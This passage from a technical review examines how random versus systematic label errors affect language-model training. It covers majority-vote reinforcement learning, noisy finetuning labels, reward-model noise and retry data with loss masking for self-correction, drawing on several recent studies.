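Here $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of questions whose majority answer is wrong, $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are the typical length and alignment of the correct gradients, and $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ are the same quantities for the sideways errors.

Suppose that a fifth of the questions have wrong labels, that errors and correct gradients are equally long, and that the correct gradients have an alignment of 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero and a batch of 256 gives

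$$R = \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{1+255\times 0.02}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{6.1}} \approx 0.18$$

The table compares this with errors that have an alignment of 0.04.

| Batch size | Misdirection with unrelated errors | Misdirection with errors aligned at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 2,560 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.28 |

Using ten times as many questions removes about two thirds of the misdirection from unrelated errors but almost none of the misdirection from aligned ones. Misdirection from aligned errors cannot fall below $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which here is $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$. Without shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.28 turns the update by only about 16 degrees, so one step does limited harm. But if the errors point in the same direction at every step, their effect builds up over training.

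Random errors are the simplest case. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each reward has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. At a flip rate of 0.2, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap falls from 1 to 0.6, or in general to $1-2\varepsilon$. Since the training method compares each answer with its group's average, only the gap matters, and the expected update is the correct one multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Below a flip rate of one half, the errors make the update smaller and noisier, but on average it points in the same direction.

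A similar calculation works for ordinary training on data with wrong answers. With $K$ options and symmetric noise at rate $\eta$, the expected gradient is the gradient from clean data multiplied by $1-\eta K/(K-1)$, plus a pull towards giving every option the same probability. The multiplier reaches zero at $\eta=(K-1)/K$, the same rate at which the right answer stops being the most common.

### The same error rate with two different results

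To check this against real models, Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates using the cosine between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A raw cosine would be misleading because each update depends on which questions were in the batch. Even two correct updates from different questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model.

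They corrected for this by splitting the questions into two halves and comparing updates across the halves. $X$ is the cosine between a majority-vote update and a correct one, $Y$ is the cosine between two correct updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. The noise from choosing questions lowers all three, and it cancels in

$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, $X$ was 0.360, $Y$ was 0.371 and $Z$ was 0.352. The corrected cosine is almost exactly 1, although the raw cosine of 0.36 looks like a large disagreement. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1, though a true cosine cannot exceed 1. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses the same kind of correction to compare gradients between datasets, because some datasets have noisier gradients than others.

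The clearest test of error structure used a fixed set of answers from the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Wilson and colleagues flipped a share of the correct rewards at random, then flipped about the same share by a rule that selected the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
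| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The length rule punishes long correct answers and rewards short wrong ones, so it favours short answers on every question. With 31% of the rewards flipped this way, the expected update pointed slightly away from the correct one, even though most rewards were still right. For random flips, the value at 31% is too noisy for a confidence interval, but the intervals at 10% and 20% include 1.

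The length rule did much more damage than the aligned errors in the worked example. One reason is that the 20% here is a share of answers, while $\varepsilon$ in Proposition 2 is a share of questions. With 16 answers per question, flipping 20% of the rewards can affect nearly every question. The errors were also over five times as aligned as the correct gradients (0.043 against 0.008). If every question is affected and the lengths are equal, the formula gives a floor of about 2.3, compared with 0.28 in the worked example.

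The damage depends on the size and direction of the errors as well as their alignment. A shared error that points along the correct update only changes the update's length. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward model, a separate model that had learned to score answers. Its errors had an alignment of 0.054, higher than the length rule's, but its corrected cosine was 0.98. The comparison covers only gradients at the start of training, because the researchers didn't train models on the flipped rewards.

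Forgetting to carry resembles the length rule in that one change to the model can produce all the wrong sums, so the gradients from those sums probably share a direction. The analogy is approximate because the experiment manipulated rewards rather than written corrections.

### Training on the majority's answer

Majority-vote errors behaved like random flips. At the start of training, the corrected cosine between majority-vote and correct updates was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all five models that Wilson and colleagues measured. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the only model they trained, the most common answer was right for about a third of the questions in the first batch, but the errors were no more aligned across questions than the gradients from a random reward. The main comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, since the correct reward gives no signal there.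 Including those questions raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 but hardly changed the corrected cosine.

The two kinds of reward did not produce equally good models, even if they push in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by taking the most common of 64 answers to each.

| Measure on MATH-500 | Before training | Majority-vote rewards, step 20 | Correct rewards, step 20 |
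|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 0.747 | 0.772 | 0.845 |
| Gain in accuracy of a single answer | – | 0.237 | 0.262 |

Majority-vote rewards delivered about 90% of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the most common answer. This is roughly the effect of lowering the temperature. The model gives its most common answer more often, but that answer itself changes less.

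It isn't clear why the runs diverged. Doubling the majority-vote batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, as one would expect if 256 questions were already enough for most errors to cancel. Errors from different steps tended to agree slightly, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. They built up faster than they would by chance, but the measurements cover only nine steps.

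The runs lasted 26 steps and used a model from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. The gradient measurements also leave out the adjustments that Adam, a common training algorithm, makes to the size of each parameter's step.

### Questions on which the majority is wrong

On a single question, majority-vote training can reinforce a wrong answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable.

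The second assumption can fail when updates from other questions interfere. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard MATH-500 problems that the untrained model got wrong by majority vote. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it got 13 of them (about 20%) right. Drawing new answers from the same model changed a wrong majority into a right one only about 7% of the time.

He and colleagues set up a more extreme test. They chose 32 maths problems for which Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave the same wrong answer in more than 40% of its attempts, and trained the model on its own majority votes. One or two of the votes were right in a few early steps, but none were right after 100 steps. The model's accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems still rose.

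In a related experiment, the model was trained on six problems, one at a time, with a reward based on its confidence in an answer instead of on votes. Although the highest-scoring answer to each training problem was mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two problems that it hadn't trained on and had previously got wrong.

These results support the view that a wrong label affects a model mainly through what the label has in common with others. They don't show what the labels had in common. It might have been a habit of reasoning, or just a habit of finishing solutions in the expected format. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes some of the early gains from such training to this formatting habit. The model also belongs to the Qwen family, so part of the improvement may not depend on the labels.

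He and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same model for 600 steps. It remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the rewards became less accurate. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, whereas training on a large one shifts its behaviour on everything. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more problems simply cancel more errors.

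Part of the difference may lie in the batch size. He and colleagues used batches of 32 questions in this experiment, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for the same model, the shared part of the gradient exceeds the rest at a batch size of about 43. The model did collapse sooner when each update used fewer questions, although this also meant more updates in each step. But even with the most stable settings He and colleagues found, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, about 40 times as long as Wilson and colleagues trained theirs.

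## How much random error and how much systematic error can training data carry?

The most direct way to measure a model's tolerance for errors is to corrupt a known share of the training labels, train on the result, and test on clean data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested image classifiers this way in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). According to Khan and Misri's summary, networks could still learn the right classes when wrong labels outnumbered right ones, and even when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes. The networks needed more training data to do this, and how much more depended on how heavily the noise diluted the correct labels.

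Noise raises the amount of data needed because the answer that is most common in the long run may not be the most common in a small sample. Suppose 40% of the notes on 38 + 47 are wrong and there are ten possible answers. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, ten notes give the right answer a clear lead about 97% of the time. If every error is 75, the same reliability takes about 100 notes. At an error rate of 20%, the two numbers are about five and nine. Agreement among the errors therefore increases the number of notes needed much more as the error rate approaches one half.

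### Support tickets with the wrong label

Khan and Misri made the comparison by finetuning a modern model, Laya, which has about 395 million parameters. Laya takes a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. A language model wrote all 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items. Finetuning on clean labels raised Laya's accuracy from 69.4% to 86.9%.

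They then corrupted some of the training labels with either symmetric or confusable-pair noise, and left the test labels unchanged. The confusable partner of each label was the wrong option that the clean models rated most probable, so the mislabeled questions about logging in might all be labeled as questions about passwords. They also trained a much simpler classifier, which counts words and short strings of characters, on the same corrupted rows.

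| Wrong labels | Laya's accuracy | Change in points | Simple classifier, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | – |
| 10%, symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 40%, symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 20%, confusable pair | 79.4% | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, confusable pair | not run | – | −35.1 |

At an error rate of 20%, Laya lost more than twice as much from systematic errors as from random ones. For the simple classifier, the gap widened at 40%, as the calculation above would suggest. With systematic errors at that rate, it lost 35 points even though the right label was still more common than the wrong one.

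Each of Laya's noisy results comes from a single training run. The 95% interval for 10% noise runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so the run doesn't show that this much noise is harmless. The confusable-pair result has two possible causes, because the wrong labels are concentrated on one option and the model already tends to confuse that option with the correct one. A run with a fixed wrong option picked at random would have separated the two, but Khan and Misri didn't do one. They also used the test items to find the confusable options, which could exaggerate the harm.

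The experiment can be used to check whether a model ignores errors that vary. With 20% symmetric noise, 548 rows had wrong labels and 2,270 had correct ones. If Laya had ignored the wrong rows, it should have done about as well as a model trained on 2,270 clean rows. But the noisy run scored 83.5%, while a clean run on only 2,108 rows scored 87.0%. Deleting the wrong rows would have barely lowered the score, whereas leaving them in lowered it by more than three points. Khan and Misri roughly estimate that the set with symmetric noise was as useful as about 1,100 clean rows, and the set with confusable-pair noise only about 455.

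The errors also lowered the model's confidence. The average probability of Laya's top answer was about 93% after clean training, 71% with 20% symmetric noise, and 54% with 40%. A model that copied the proportions in its data would show a similar drop, since it would give the right answer a probability of about 80% or 60%. But part of Laya's drop occurred because its training program adjusts the model's confidence on a held-back slice of the training rows, which also contained wrong labels in the noisy runs.

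### Two options or thousands

Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned three language models on data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the target answers were wrong. Their three tasks differ in how much the wrong answers can vary, though they didn't directly compare random errors with systematic ones. In the first task, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative, so every mislabeled positive review has the same wrong label. In question answering, they replaced the answer with one taken at random from another question. In translation, they replaced the French sentence with an unrelated one.

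| Model | Reviews, accuracy | Question answering, F1 | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 35.5 → 31.6 | 5.1 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 → 57.7 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 44.8 → 42.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 → 85.1 | 85.7 → 73.9 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

The table compares training on clean data with training on 40% wrong answers. F1 and BLEU both measure how closely an answer matches a reference. The two models that could translate lost very little when 40% of the translations in their training data were nonsense. On reviews, Qwen2's score fell most of the way to chance. These results are what we would expect if scattered errors cancel out and matching errors accumulate, but the three scores are on different scales, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Some scores are also erratic. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on question answering with 30% wrong answers and 73.9 with 40%.

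Li and Sen also put errors in the inputs, adding typing mistakes or bad grammar to the same shares of the reviews, passages and English sentences. Nearly every score stayed within three points of the clean result, and several rose slightly. Because of loss masking, the model was never trained to produce these mistakes. An error rate of 40% therefore means little unless one knows whether the errors are in the inputs or the targets.

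### Errors that nobody planted

Injected noise stands in for the errors in real datasets, which may follow neither pattern. To get an idea of how real errors are structured, Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test items independently. It disagreed with the existing labels on 3.5% of the items. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on questions with named options, the second model chose the confusable partner, compared with about nine expected by chance. A stricter way of choosing the partners lowers the count from 16 to 11. Errors in model-written labels therefore seem to lean towards the systematic kind, but the evidence is thin. If 3.5% of the training labels were wrong, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 points for symmetric errors and 1.3 points for confusable ones.

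Errors already in the training data can lower a system's accuracy even when its design seems to be the limit. One example comes from word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding, for instance, whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverside or a business. For years the best specialised systems scored between about 79% and 83%. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used recent language models to relabel SemCor, the standard training corpus, and retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. The systems improved by several points on test sets that the relabelling hadn't touched.

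The original labels had evidently done some harm, even though the systems had learned a great deal from them. We can't tell from the comparison whether the errors were random or systematic. Some of the gain may also have come from labels that were more consistent rather than more correct. On hard items, three professional lexicographers often disagreed about the right sense, because the dictionary draws finer distinctions than people can apply reliably. A single model may apply those distinctions more uniformly than a group of human annotators.

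### Sums that are nearly right

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, injected both random errors and imitations of a model's own mistakes into training data. They first trained a small, 14-million-parameter model on correct sums of up to 16 digits. They then had it answer 17-digit sums, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this with one more digit each time. When the numbers were written with the units first, which makes carrying easier, the model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

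When the model made mistakes, wrong digits were usually off by one and missing digits were usually near the end of the answer. To see how much error the process could tolerate, Lee and colleagues replaced a share of the model's answers with wrong ones after 5 or 20 rounds, then continued for five more. Some replacements were random numbers of the right length. Others imitated the model's own mistakes by changing the last three digits by one, dropping one to three of them, or both.

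The imitations did more harm than the random numbers, even though they were much closer to the correct answers. A random number gets about nine digits in ten wrong, while the imitations changed only the last three digits of an answer. The imitations shared an error pattern that transfers from one sum to the next, either stopping early or making a mistake near the end. With enough injected errors, accuracy on longer sums collapsed, but the model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5.

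More data did not make a model's own errors less harmful either. Lee and colleagues took ten models trained on sums of up to 10 digits and had each one answer between 10,000 and one million 11-digit sums. They then trained each model on its own answers, repeating the smaller sets more often to keep the total number of 11-digit examples constant. Models that started with an accuracy below 98% got worse as the number of different sums grew. Random errors should do less harm in a larger set, because it contains more correct sums to outweigh them. A plausible explanation is that a model can memorise a few wrong answers individually, but when the same kind of mistake appears in thousands of different sums, it is easier to learn the mistake as a habit.

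A pattern can also make errors easier to find. When the numbers were written in the usual order, training on unfiltered answers failed after a few rounds. The researchers then discarded answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in their batch, without checking whether any were right. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits.

For errors without such an obvious sign, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, a single model was right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. The vote removes mistakes that only one model makes but not those that at least four share, so the remaining errors are likely to be more systematic than the discarded ones.

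### Solutions with a wrong final answer

Calling a worked solution wrong doesn't show how many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a solution to 38 + 47 says that 8 and 7 make 14 but still ends with 85. Only that one step is wrong. If the solution instead continues from the 14, it ends with 84, so the answer is wrong too. Havrilla and Iyer (2024) studied this difference in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data with Algorithmic Chains of Thought*. They found that language models tolerate many local mistakes but are very sensitive to mistakes that corrupt all the later steps, according to *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025).

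Chandra and colleagues trained models on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. They had Google's Gemma-2-27B write many solutions to each problem, sorted these by final answer, and finetuned smaller models on either the right or the wrong ones. They also trained on human-written solutions where those existed.

| Task and model trained | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
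|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems), Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| GSM8K (school problems), Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MBPP (short programs), Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown (number puzzles), Gemma-2-2B | – | 36% | 16% |

Training on a model's wrong solutions led to higher scores than training on people's correct ones, but the two sets also differ in style. Training on the larger model's paraphrases of the human solutions, instead of the originals, raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH from 30% to 37%, the highest of any training set. The last two columns show the effect of errors more clearly, because the same model wrote both sets. Training on the wrong answers lowered scores by two to four points on MATH and MBPP, but did not lower them on GSM8K. Each figure is the best test score reached during training, so differences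 of a point or two may not mean much.

The losses are small because a wrong answer often follows mostly sound work. The researchers read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed solutions counted some combinations of courses twice and still happened to reach the correct total of 9. Sorting by final answer is therefore a poor way to separate good reasoning from bad. The slips presumably vary from problem to problem, while the way of setting up an equation or checking a case recurs across many solutions.

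The exception is Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers kept only wrong solutions that obeyed the rules, so these shared a format and used only legal moves. The models, which had solved none of the puzzles without examples before training, did learn something from these solutions. But the test measures whether a model can find a correct solution, and a wrong one never shows a search that succeeds.

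To remove the sound part of the reasoning, Chandra and colleagues asked the larger model for solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false theorems. They mixed these with solutions that had the right answer and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

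Training only on thoroughly flawed solutions made the model worse than it was before finetuning, when it solved 12% of the problems without examples. Making a quarter of the solutions thoroughly flawed hurt performance about as much as using ordinary wrong-answer solutions for every problem. At the start of training, the model's loss was similar on the flawed and good solutions, so unfamiliar style probably doesn't explain the decline. The experiment shows that the model's apparent tolerance for wrong answers depends on how much correct reasoning comes with them, but not whether the flaws shared a pattern.

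### Systematic errors that do no harm

A result from reward modelling seems to contradict the rest. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score responses, using data in which people had compared two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (the first is much worse) to +3 (the first is much better). They corrupted the labels with two kinds of noise. What they call systematic shift noise moved a label by one level, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven levels. The table gives the average score on RewardBench, a test of how often a model ranks the better response higher.

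| Labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm, while replacing every label at random reduced the model's accuracy to nearly the 50% it would get by guessing. In the one-level shift, each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors were random rather than systematic and largely cancelled out. They were also too small to reverse a preference. A label of +1 could become 0 or +2 but not −1, whereas a random replacement for it would be negative three times in seven. The experiment compares small random errors with large ones and doesn't test the effect of a bias shared by all the labels.

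Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that their method absorbs systematic bias because the model learns the boundaries between levels. To absorb a shift in a single direction, the boundaries would have to move together. The version they tested keeps them symmetrical around zero, so it couldn't have made this adjustment.

Some shared biases are harmless for a simpler reason. Suppose a grader gives every answer to a question $x$ the same number of extra points, $b(x)$, perhaps because the question is hard. If $r(x,y)$ is the proper score for answer $y$, the difference between two answers is

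$$\big[r(x,y)+b(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y')+b(x)\big]=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

If a grader adds the same number of points to every answer to a question, the bias cancels completely when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, however large it is. A model trained only on these differences can't learn the bias. The same is true in reinforcement learning when the program compares each answer's score with the average for all the answers to that question. If the extra points also depend on the answer, they don't cancel. A grader who adds two points to every long answer can change which answer scores higher, much like the rule in the last section that flipped rewards by length.

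A constant bias can still do harm if someone uses the scores for something other than ranking. For example, a developer might keep only the solutions that score at least 7 out of 10. A grader who adds two points to every solution doesn't change the ranking but lets in solutions that deserved a 5.

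## When a mistake and its correction share a text, which is learned?

Most of the experiments so far put right and wrong answers in separate examples. Retry data puts them in the same text, as when the tutor writes "38 + 47 = 75. No, the 1 is missing: 85." Let $x$ be the question, $w$ the wrong answer, and $c$ everything the tutor writes after it. The loss on this note then splits into two parts:

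$$L = -\log p_\theta(w \mid x) - \log p_\theta(c \mid x, w)$$

The first part of the note trains the model to write 75 after "38 + 47 =", and the second part trains it to write the correction after 75. A model can learn both because they apply at different points in the text. If every note looked like this, a fully trained model would write 75 and then correct it every time. The note doesn't train the model to write 85 straight after the equals sign, so the model has to learn that from other notes.

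Whether retry data helps depends on how it changes $m$, the chance that the model makes a mistake at a given step of a solution, and $q$, the chance that it then recovers. The chance that the step stays wrong is $m(1-q)$.

Suppose a model writes solutions of 18 steps, never corrects itself, and gets 78% of solutions right. It then makes a mistake at about 1.4% of steps. To get 94% right, it could leave only about 0.34% of steps wrong, so it would have to correct three quarters of its mistakes. But if the training that taught it to correct mistakes also taught it to make them at half of all steps, it would have to correct more than 99% of them.

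### What loss masking removes

Loss masking keeps the wrong answer in the text but drops the first part of the loss. Suppose that a share $r$ of the notes contain the slip and the rest go straight to the right answer, $a$. Averaged over the notes, the loss at the point just after the equals sign is

$$-r\log p_\theta(w \mid x) - (1-r)\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

Without masking, a fully trained model again matches the proportions in its data, so it gives the wrong answer a probability of $r$. Masking removes the first term, and the remaining loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, whatever $r$ is. The model still reads the wrong answer before it predicts the correction, so it can still learn to correct mistakes.

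In principle, masking lets a model learn to correct a mistake without learning to make it. But the developer has to know exactly which tokens make up the mistake, which is hard when mistakes and corrections are interwoven. If a tutor writes "No, it isn't 75, it's 85", the wrong answer also appears inside the correction. Masking also doesn't fix mistakes the model already makes for other reasons.

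### Mistakes at half the steps

The main evidence that retry data works comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), part of the series *Physics of Language Models*. They wanted full control over the mistakes, so they used a program to write school maths problems. Each problem lists quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, and asks for one of them. The arithmetic is easy because all numbers wrap round at 23, so that 17 + 13 = 7. The hard part is finding the right order in which to calculate the quantities. At each step, the model names a quantity and calculates it, and its most common mistake is to name one before it has calculated everything that quantity depends on.

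The program makes retry data by inserting mistakes of this kind. Before each step, with a probability called the retry rate, it writes the name of a random quantity that the model can't calculate yet, followed by a special token that means "go back". It may then insert another mistake in the same way before it gives the right step.

The researchers trained models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on harder ones. All the models processed the same number of tokens, so those with higher retry rates trained on fewer problems. The table shows the share of 23-operation problems they solved.

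| Retry rate | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 90.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Masking had no consistent benefit. At the lower retry rates, it raised accuracy by two to four points in this version of the problems, where the question comes before the description, but lowered it by three to five points in a version where the question comes last.

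The models also made far fewer mistakes than their training data contained. At a retry rate of 0.2, an 18-step solution contains between four and five inserted mistakes on average, but models trained on such solutions without masking went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on hard problems. At a retry rate of 0.5, the average rises to 18 inserted mistakes, but models trained without masking went back only two to four times on the hardest problems. Masking reduced this to about 0.3. These counts cover only solutions that reached the right answer, and the models usually went back more often in those that failed.

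### Does variety among the mistakes explain this?

The plurality rule is one explanation. The inserted mistakes are random, while each step has only one or a few correct continuations. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight possible mistakes. At a retry rate of 0.5, each correct continuation has a probability of 0.25 and each mistake has a probability of 0.0625. A model that favours the most probable option will therefore write a correct step, even though half of the steps in its data start with a mistake.

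The researchers suggest this explanation but don't test it. It would account for the low number of mistakes, but not for the rise in accuracy. With masking, the model isn't trained to make the mistakes, and its accuracy still rises about as much. The gain must come from the corrections, either because the model uses them when it goes wrong or because learning to spot a premature step also teaches it to avoid one.

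A second experiment gives some indirect evidence. Real mistakes with reliable corrections are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake mistakes, which a program can insert. Inserting these takes no understanding of the solution. The program picks a step from later in the same solution, names it too early, and goes back. Some of these steps are not mistakes, because the order of two steps often doesn't matter. In a third version, the program picks any quantity in the problem that hasn't yet appeared in the solution, including quantities the solution never needs. The next table gives accuracy on 23-operation problems with the question last, all without masking. Training without mistakes gave 77.7% on this test.

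| Inserted mistakes | Retry rate 0.2 | Retry rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that the model can't calculate yet | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| Later steps of the same solution | 91.0% | 61.1% |
| Any quantity not yet mentioned | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Fake mistakes worked almost as well as real ones at a retry rate of 0.2, but those taken from later steps did serious harm at 0.5. The plurality rule predicts some of this, because when only two steps remain, the last step is the only possible fake mistake, and at a retry rate of 0.5 it is as common as the right continuation. The third version, which draws on more quantities, did much less harm.

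But masking should then have prevented the collapse, and it instead lowered accuracy further, to 43.9%. A better explanation may be that the corrections contradict each other. If two steps can come in either order, the same step is sometimes followed by a "go back" token and sometimes by its own calculation. At a high retry rate, a model could learn to abandon good steps. This is an inference from how the program builds the data, and Ye and colleagues don't examine it.

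A direct test of the role of variety would keep the retry rate fixed and change only how the program chooses the mistake. It would choose at random in one dataset, as before, and follow a rule in the other, such as always naming the premature quantity that appears first in the problem. If variety protects the model, the model should make many more mistakes after training without masking on the second dataset than on the first. With masking, the two datasets should lead to similar numbers of mistakes.

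### Noticing a mistake without fixing it

To recover from a mistake, a model has to detect it and then do something different on the next attempt. Ye and colleagues separated these two abilities in models trained only on correct solutions. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict whether the model could calculate the quantity it had just named. When the probe indicated a mistake, they deleted the step and had the model try again, up to ten times per solution.

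On the hardest problems in the version with the question last, this raised accuracy from 78% to only about 80%. With a perfect detector in place of the probe, accuracy reached 84% to 87%, still well below the 94% achieved by training on retry data. Trying again helps little if the model draws from the same probabilities as before. A model trained on retry data, by contrast, still has its mistake in context when it makes its second attempt.

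Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap in models trained on corrections. They finetuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. They trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions. In the other copy's training data, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The researchers masked the errors.

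They also tried to make the errors realistic. For multiplication, they studied the mistakes that finetuned models made, such as forgotten carries and single wrong digits, and wrote a program that produced the same types. They tested the program against 100 solutions with a calculation error from each model. Given 10,000 attempts at each error, it reproduced at least 95% of the errors exactly.

The inserted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma, so "fails" in the title is slightly too strong.

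To find out what the models had learned, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and let the error-trained copy continue. They compared inserted errors with errors the cleanly trained copy had made. The second kind are close to on-policy errors, which are mistakes made by the model being trained, but they come from a different copy.

| Model and task | What the researchers counted | Inserted errors | Sister model's errors |
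|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Errors recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Errors corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Errors recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Errors recognised | 83% | 20% |

The paper reports that when a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again, and that sampling at a higher temperature didn't change this much. The exact frequency is unclear, because "almost always" can't be true for Qwen on multiplication. There, the model repeated the error in 25% of its failed corrections, but the table implies that it had recognised the error in more than 60% of them.

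One plausible explanation is that an inserted error lands on a random step, usually one that the model would have got right. The model can then catch the error by comparing the step in the text with the step it would have written. This doesn't work for the model's own errors, because the two steps are the same. Even if the model notices its error some other way, repeating the calculation is likely to give the same wrong result.

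The Sudoku results fit this explanation. Checking a move against the rules is easy, so a model that had learned to do so should have recognised errors from any source. Wu and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that the model learns to calculate and to check separately, but not to use the result of the check to change the calculation.

Ye and colleagues' models showed a similar weakness. Their probe was about 99% accurate when they tested it on every possible quantity, but it detected the model's own mistakes only about 60% of the time when they tested it immediately after those mistakes.

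Kumar and colleagues (2024) developed SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct their own answers. According to Wu and colleagues, this work had already shown that finetuning on ready-made corrections can fail because the mistakes in the data differ from those the model makes later. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the mistakes itself, so they change as the model changes. Wu and colleagues think their results partly explain why reinforcement learning has been so effective, but they don't report reinforcement-learning results for their own two tasks, so the comparison is indirect.

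### Training only a small part of the model

Full finetuning of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices that adjust their effect. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can change the model.

Ye and colleagues used LoRA to finetune models on retry data after training them only on correct solutions. At a retry rate of 0.2, no LoRA rank improved on the original 78.3% accuracy for 23-operation problems with the question first. At the smallest rank, accuracy fell to 59.4% without masking and 73.0% with it. Masking mattered much more here than in pretraining, perhaps because a small adjustment can't keep the mistakes separate from the corrections. At a retry rate of 0.5, high ranks with masking raised accuracy slightly, to about 81%.

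Full finetuning on the same kind of retry data reached 88.6% at a retry rate of 0.2, about the same as pretraining on it from the start. The finetuning used as many tokens as the original training, so Ye and colleagues regard it as continued pretraining. A model can evidently learn to correct itself after error-free pretraining if enough of its parameters can change and it is trained on enough examples.

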